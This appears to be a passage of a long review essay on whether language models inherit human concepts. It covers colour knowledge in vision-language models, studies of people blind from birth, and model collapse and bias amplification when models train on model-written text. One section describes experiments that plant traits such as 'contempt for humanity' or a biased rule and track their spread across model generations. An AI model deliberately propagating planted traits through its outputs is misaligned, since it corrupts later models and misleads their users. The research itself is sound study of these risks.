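GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, unlike GPT-3.5 and PaLM. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Gemini improved most on the features most closely related to sight. How strongly a feature was related to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Ratings of touch improved too, perhaps because a picture of a cactus gives some information about how it feels.

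GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and OpenAI has published little about them. The 2023 version of the study partly addresses this problem. When the researchers ranked the features by how closely they related to some other feature instead of sight, the pattern weakened, and it disappeared when that other feature had little to do with sight. General improvement alone would probably not produce that result, but the evidence comes from only two pairs of models.

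Image captions probably don't state ordinary colours more often than other text does. *Is BERT Blind?* (2023) reports that in LAION's captions, as in Google Books, the colour most associated with bananas was green, and for cherries it was black. Models trained on such captions nevertheless did well on questions about how things look, probably because they had learned from the pictures.

Pictures do not remove every difference between models and people. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) uses a board game in which players find the colour on a grid that best fits a word. Vision-language models that did well chose nearly the same squares as people for "banana", "pumpkin" and "pig". Overall, models got broad colours right but missed the particular shades that people agree on. Some chose the same blue square for "apple", "axolotl" and "toad". A model that makes this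 mistake probably has trouble with the grid, since it is unlikely to have learned that apples are blue.

Success through pictures both helps and complicates the inheritance argument. A model that learns the colour of bananas from photographs has learned it from the world, much as a child does, without needing anyone's biases to be passed on through language. If vision-language models come to share more human concepts than text-only models do, the difference measures what text did not carry.

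### What people blind from birth know

People who have been blind from birth speak the same languages as sighted people and share their biology, apart from sight. If they lack knowledge that sighted people have, then language and this shared biology were not enough to supply it. If they have that knowledge and a language model does not, the model's lack of sight is probably not the reason.

In 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared 20 adults blind from birth with sighted adults on tasks about what animals look like. The two groups largely agreed about size, shape and skin texture. They disagreed most about colour, although sighted people found colour the easiest to put into words. If blind people had learned mainly by remembering descriptions such as "elephants are grey", they should have known colour best. The blind participants' mistakes suggested that they had inferred an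 animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is and where it lives.

Kim, Bedny and colleagues found in 2021 that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a colour than two cars were. They gave similar explanations for this and made similar guesses about invented objects. The blind adults had apparently learned more from language about why things have the colours they do than about which colours they have.

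Large language models may have the opposite strength. They gave the usual colour for more than 80% of one-colour objects in Liu and colleagues' test, but they were trained on far more text than any person has read, and can pick up facts from it that a blind person rarely hears. Their answers are therefore poor evidence that they reason about colour as people do. The questions about invented objects would be a better test.

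The most telling evidence on the premise about concepts comes from a 2007 study in which Andrew Connolly, Lila Gleitman and Sharon Thompson-Schill gave people the names of three things at a time and asked which was the odd one out. For fruits and vegetables, colour influenced the choices of sighted people but not those of people blind from birth, even the blind participants who knew the colours of the items. For household objects, whose colour is a poor guide to what they are, the two groups made similar choices.

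These blind participants had human minds and had learned from other people that strawberries are red, but they still did not use that fact when judging similarity. It is therefore unsurprising that a language model can rate a concept's connection to the senses or to emotion without relying on that connection. The comparison is imperfect because blind people can touch and taste a strawberry, and a text-only model cannot. Since the model has even less to build on, the result counts more strongly against the inheritance argument.

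### Whether relations between words are enough

A defender of the premise can reply that concepts consist largely of relations. On this view, having the concept of a lemon means knowing that lemons are sour, resemble limes more than bananas and grow on trees, and that people squeeze them over fish. Text is full of such relations, and a network that learns them all has learned what matters about the concept for reasoning, even if it cannot taste or see. People learn what inflation or a quark is almost entirely through words, and few would doubt that they have the concepts.

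Much of the evidence supports this reply. Even Word2Vec captures the rough boundaries of human categories, large models recover colours that writers seldom mention, and blind people reason about colour much as sighted people do. The reply is strongest for concepts that people also learn mainly through language, because the network and the person then learn from the same kind of source.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, object that models only borrow these relations. People can check a sentence about snow by looking at snow, whereas a text-trained model has access only to what people have already written. The model avoids the *symbol grounding problem*, the question of how words come to be about things, rather than solving it, because it uses content that people have already connected to the world. Floridi and colleagues conclude that any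 apparent understanding in a model derives from human experience.

Nearly all of this is consistent with the inheritance argument, since that is the argument that models get their conceptual structure from people. Structure acquired from people could still make a network generalise as they do.

A more damaging objection is that the relations in text fit more than one way of judging similarity. The two learners who agreed about which animals are birds would also agree with nearly everything people write about robins and penguins, including that penguins cannot fly. They differ only in how much flying counts when they meet a new case. Similarly, Connolly and colleagues' blind participants knew the same facts about fruit as sighted people but gave colour a different weight.

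The defender can answer that feature weights leave traces in text too. People express surprise at birds that cannot fly, and they choose some comparisons over others. A network trained on enough of this text might learn how much each feature matters to people, and it probably could for flight, which people discuss a great deal. It would learn much less about how the shape of a handle or the feel of a fabric affects which things seem alike. The same is probably true of Quine's innate standard of similarity, which a network is unlikely to find in text because people had little need to put it into words.

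## What happens when models learn from text written by models

The inheritance argument assumes that people wrote the training text. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, language models have written a growing share of it, so newer models learn partly from what older ones wrote. Smith calls the likely consequences a pressing question for research on iterated learning.

### Where a chain of models would settle

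If every learner in a chain is a copy of the same model and acts as a sampler, the chain should settle at that model's prior, even if it began with human text. The prior is the model's set of biases before it learns from the chain's text, so it includes anything the model learned from people in earlier training.

Whether the resulting text would look human therefore depends on how many of people's biases the models inherited. If they inherited all of them, a chain of models would end up producing the same kind of text as a chain of people. The text would drift away from human preferences only where the models' biases differ from people's.

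If people and models both write, the outcome falls between what each would produce alone. Suppose that learners hear one signal that is 90% reliable, as in the earlier example with two languages, and that people give language 1 a prior of 0.7. In chains of people, language 1's share is then 70%. If a quarter of the learners, chosen at random, are models with a prior of 0.3, the share falls to 60%, the same as the average prior. If the models' prior is 0.01, the share falls to 40%, although the average prior is 53%. Models with such a strong preference pull people towards it, like the stubborn learners that Navarro and colleagues simulated.

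### Losing rare forms by chance

Text can also deteriorate when models have no preferences of their own. Suppose that a model reproduces the frequencies in its training text perfectly, and that a construction occurs in one sentence out of 10,000. A sample of 10,000 sentences has a 37% chance of not containing it at all. A model that learns only from that sample will never produce the construction, so later models cannot learn it either. Eventually only one form survives, as in the coin-toss chains of a model that merely repeats proportions. (A Bayesian sampler avoids this because its prior gives lost forms some probability, so they can return.)

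This is the simplest case of *model collapse*, a degenerative process in which the output of each generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. The term comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), first released as a preprint in 2023. Models lose information about rare events in early collapse, and by late collapse their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. Chance is the main cause, but limits on what a network can represent and flaws in how it learns also contribute.

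Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia articles. They had it write a same-sized collection of text, trained the next model on that collection, and so on. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real articles. When later models saw none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

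Losing variety and acquiring a slant appear to be separate problems. *Bias Amplification* (Wang, 2025) found that GPT-2's political bias moved further right with each generation, even when measures against model collapse worked. Different groups of neurons seemed to cause the two effects.

### When models amplify a bias

*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory of iterated learning to chains of language models, where each model learns from the previous one's output. It treats each model as a maximiser, which always picks the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. The theory therefore predicts that the chain settles on a single hypothesis with a higher prior than its close rivals. If a filter screens the output in each generation, the chain settles on a hypothesis with a higher prior than its close rivals among those that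 pass.

In one experiment, models inferred which objects turned on a light, wrote new examples based on their rule, and passed the examples on to the next generation. The researchers introduced a bias by naming one object "screen" and adding an irrelevant instruction to turn off the screen afterwards, which made the models more likely to infer that the screen did not turn on the light. The bias grew over the generations, especially when the examples gave little information about the other objects.

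The researchers then had a program check each new rule against the original eight examples. For one version of GPT-3.5, the average number of examples that the final rule explained rose from 4.8 to 7.7. But the planted bias appeared in 80% of the final rules, up from 70% without the check. In the other three models, the check did not make the bias less common either. Rules with and without the bias fitted the original examples equally well, so checking for accuracy could not remove the bias.

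Other experiments have found much less amplification. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models traits such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, then trained a series of models on one another's output. When every generation started again from the original model, the traits mostly faded or stayed the same. A trait grew stronger in only 12 of the 270 runs in which the models wrote documents. When traits were amplified, the text usually became less coherent.

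These results fit the theorem better than they might seem to. The original model did not have the planted trait, so a chain that kept returning to that model should have lost it. Larger samples from each generation preserved the traits for longer, just as clearer signals slow change in a chain of Bayesian learners. By contrast, Ren and colleagues put their bias in the instructions that every generation received.

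Traits did grow reliably when Roe and colleagues kept training the same model instead of starting again, and taught it in each generation to prefer its own recent answers to the original model's. Companies also train their models on preferences between answers, but they do not usually reward a model simply for sounding less like its predecessor.

### Ten generations of ordinary language

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) looks for effects of iterated learning on grammar in two models with seven billion weights each, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. In each of ten generations, a model wrote 50,000 passages, which became the training text for the next generation.

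The researchers measured compositionality in English by checking whether sentences with similar meanings also had similar structures, as "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student" do. Text written by people scored 0.43. The table shows the scores for LLaMA-2.

| Training text passed on | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All passages | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
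| The most useful 70% | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| All passages, starting from artificially regular text | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

A larger model chose the useful passages by testing whether a reader could answer questions about them, whether they were consistent, and whether a summary could preserve their meaning. Keeping a random 70% did not help, and the final score was 0.33. Guo and colleagues compare the filter to the need to communicate, which had kept artificial languages from losing most of their words when people learned them from one another in chains. They think the pressure to learn makes language more systematic at first, but then removes useful distinctions if there is no need to communicate.

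The filter is a loose substitute for communication, since nobody replied to the passages or acted on them. It may also have worked because the larger model had trained on human text and could reintroduce human standards in every generation. The initial rise is less certain than the later fall, particularly for the artificially regular text, where the score increased by only 0.02.

The share of regular word forms rose from 62% to 87% in English, from 48% to 70% in German and from 71% to 91% in Turkish. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" was still in use after ten. Filtering slowed the change in English, where the share rose only to 71%. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared earlier than basic sentence types.

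Every generation started from the same base model, which had already been trained on a large amount of human text. The chain therefore reflects the prior of a trained model rather than that of an untrained network. "Went" may have survived because the base model had already learned it, not because each generation learned it from the last. The preference for regular verbs could come from human text or from the network's design. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to start each generation with random weights and train it only on the previous generation's output.

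This is a single study of small models from 2023, and larger models may lose less from one generation to the next. It also replaced all the training text in each generation. According to Guo and colleagues, Matthias Gerstgrasser and others found in 2024 that collapse does not occur when new machine-written text is added to the existing data.

### Languages made by people and models together

In another letter to *Nature*, *AI model collapse might be prevented by studying human language transmission* (2024), Smith and colleagues suggested that the need to be expressive might prevent collapse. *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that have to communicate develop languages like those of people. It compared 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of models and 15 person-model pairs. The model was always Llama 3 with 70 billion weights.

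Each pair started with random words for 15 pictures, which varied in shape, colour and number. The partners then took turns naming a picture for the other to pick out from four. At the end, each partner named all 27 possible pictures. The 15 participants who played with a model were told that their partner was human, and nine believed it.

All three kinds of pair learned to communicate, but their languages differed. Only 62% of the words in the models' languages were unique, compared with 84% in people's. The models' words were also longer, shared more of their parts and followed a stricter order. People were more flexible, and some repeated a word to show number, as in "pufepufe" for two green shapes. The models kept using the same word for different pictures even when they had to communicate, perhaps because the other pictures on the screen usually made the meaning clear.

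Mixed pairs of a person and a model produced languages more like those of people than those of models. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the model was the more flexible partner. This offers some hope that people will keep shared language human, but the person in each pair supplied half of the words, and the model had the current vocabulary in its prompt. Mixed pairs also communicated less successfully than pairs of people, getting 66% correct in the final round compared with 80%.

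These pairs did not pass their languages on, but *Searching for Structure* (2024), an earlier study with the same game, passed languages along chains of models. The languages became easier for the models to learn but less like human languages. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with chains that mix people and models, which would be the closest laboratory equivalent of today's web.

### How much text models now write

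*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training data. It estimates that by August 2026, 24% of pages contained text written or edited by AI, up from almost none before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

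The increase was uneven. The estimate was 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English. It was 30% for addresses ending in .com and about 6% for those ending in .edu or .gov. On the few hundred sites most central to the web's network of links, it was 12%, and on the least central sites it was 28%.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives a much lower figure. In July 2026, 10% of the English pages sampled showed significant signs of AI writing. Both studies used Common Crawl and the same detection program, but Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English, corrected for the detectors' errors and left out pages with very little text. The two estimates for English differ by a factor of three, so the upward trend is much more certain than the exact share of AI-written pages.

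New pages matter more for predicting what future models will read. In a Pew Research Center survey, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI writing in over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. However, they could find a publication date for only 10% to 15% of pages, and these may not be typical of the rest.

### Whether people are starting to write and talk like models

A rise in words that models favour is better evidence about people when it appears in speech than in text, which models may have helped to write. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, have since extended their study to podcasts published up to April 2026. They used software to select unscripted conversations, and compared the words that ChatGPT favours with other words that had similar trends before its release.

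In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in about 44% more episodes than expected between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. "Delve" later fell to 15% below the expected level, as people began to recognise it as a sign of AI writing and newer models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common.

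In one experiment, 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything unusual about the chatbot's vocabulary. People also pick up words from one another in this way, so the effect is not specific to chatbots.

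The evidence from a smaller study is weaker. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) compared 22 million words of conversation from before and after 2022. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common and six less common, but only five of the increases were statistically significant. Synonyms of these words showed no overall change. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the shift.

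These studies are all about vocabulary. A person can start saying "delve into" instead of "explore" without changing which things they count as birds or bottles. The studies did not test whether contact with models changes the boundaries of people's concepts or how people generalise from examples.

### Whether human selection is enough

People decide which machine-written text to publish, correct, link to or ignore. If they keep what is useful, they may act like the filter that preserved compositionality in Guo and colleagues' experiment. AI text makes up a smaller share of the most central sites, which suggests that people might be selecting this way, although those sites also contain many older pages. People can also reject a mannerism, as they seem to have done with "delve".

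Text written before 2022 also still exists, and even a small amount may help a lot. According to Tom's Guide's *AI is destroying itself with 'data cannibalism'*, physicists showed in 2026 that a single real data point prevents collapse in some simple statistical models, however much machine-made data surrounds it. But even if models avoid complete collapse, their text could still be much more regular than anything people would write, or lean towards a model's preferences, as happened with GPT-2's politics.

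Selection is also limited to what models produce. Suppose people like two forms equally, but models write one 99% of the time and the other 1%. If people are twice as likely to publish text with the rarer form, its share rises only to 2%. Editors would have to add the rarer form themselves to restore the balance. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) describes a translation experiment in which the French word "présidentes", for female presidents, disappeared entirely, so choosing among those translations could not have brought it back.

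Human selection may even have caused some of the models' peculiarities. Models overuse *delve* and similar words, and the training text does not seem to explain this. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports evidence that the overuse comes from a later stage of training, in which people rate the models' answers. If so, the preference came from a small group of human raters, and a few widely used models then spread it much more widely.

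Yakura and colleagues argue that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor for models, because people also learn from models. They simulated a network of speakers in which one source never changed its preferred word. The word spread much further when that source had many direct contacts, as a popular chatbot does, and it reached speakers who had no contact with the source.

The case for human selection is strongest for errors and noticeable habits. But a learner's biases matter most where two ways of saying or grouping something are equally acceptable, and there the case is weak because people have no reason to reject either one. Ren and colleagues' accuracy check failed to remove the planted bias for the same reason.

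People's contact with models also makes the inheritance argument harder to test. Until recently, if a model and a person shared an arbitrary preference, the person could not have learned it from the model. Participants in new experiments may have spent years talking to chatbots, so researchers will need to compare models with people who have hardly used chatbots, or with judgments people gave before 2022.
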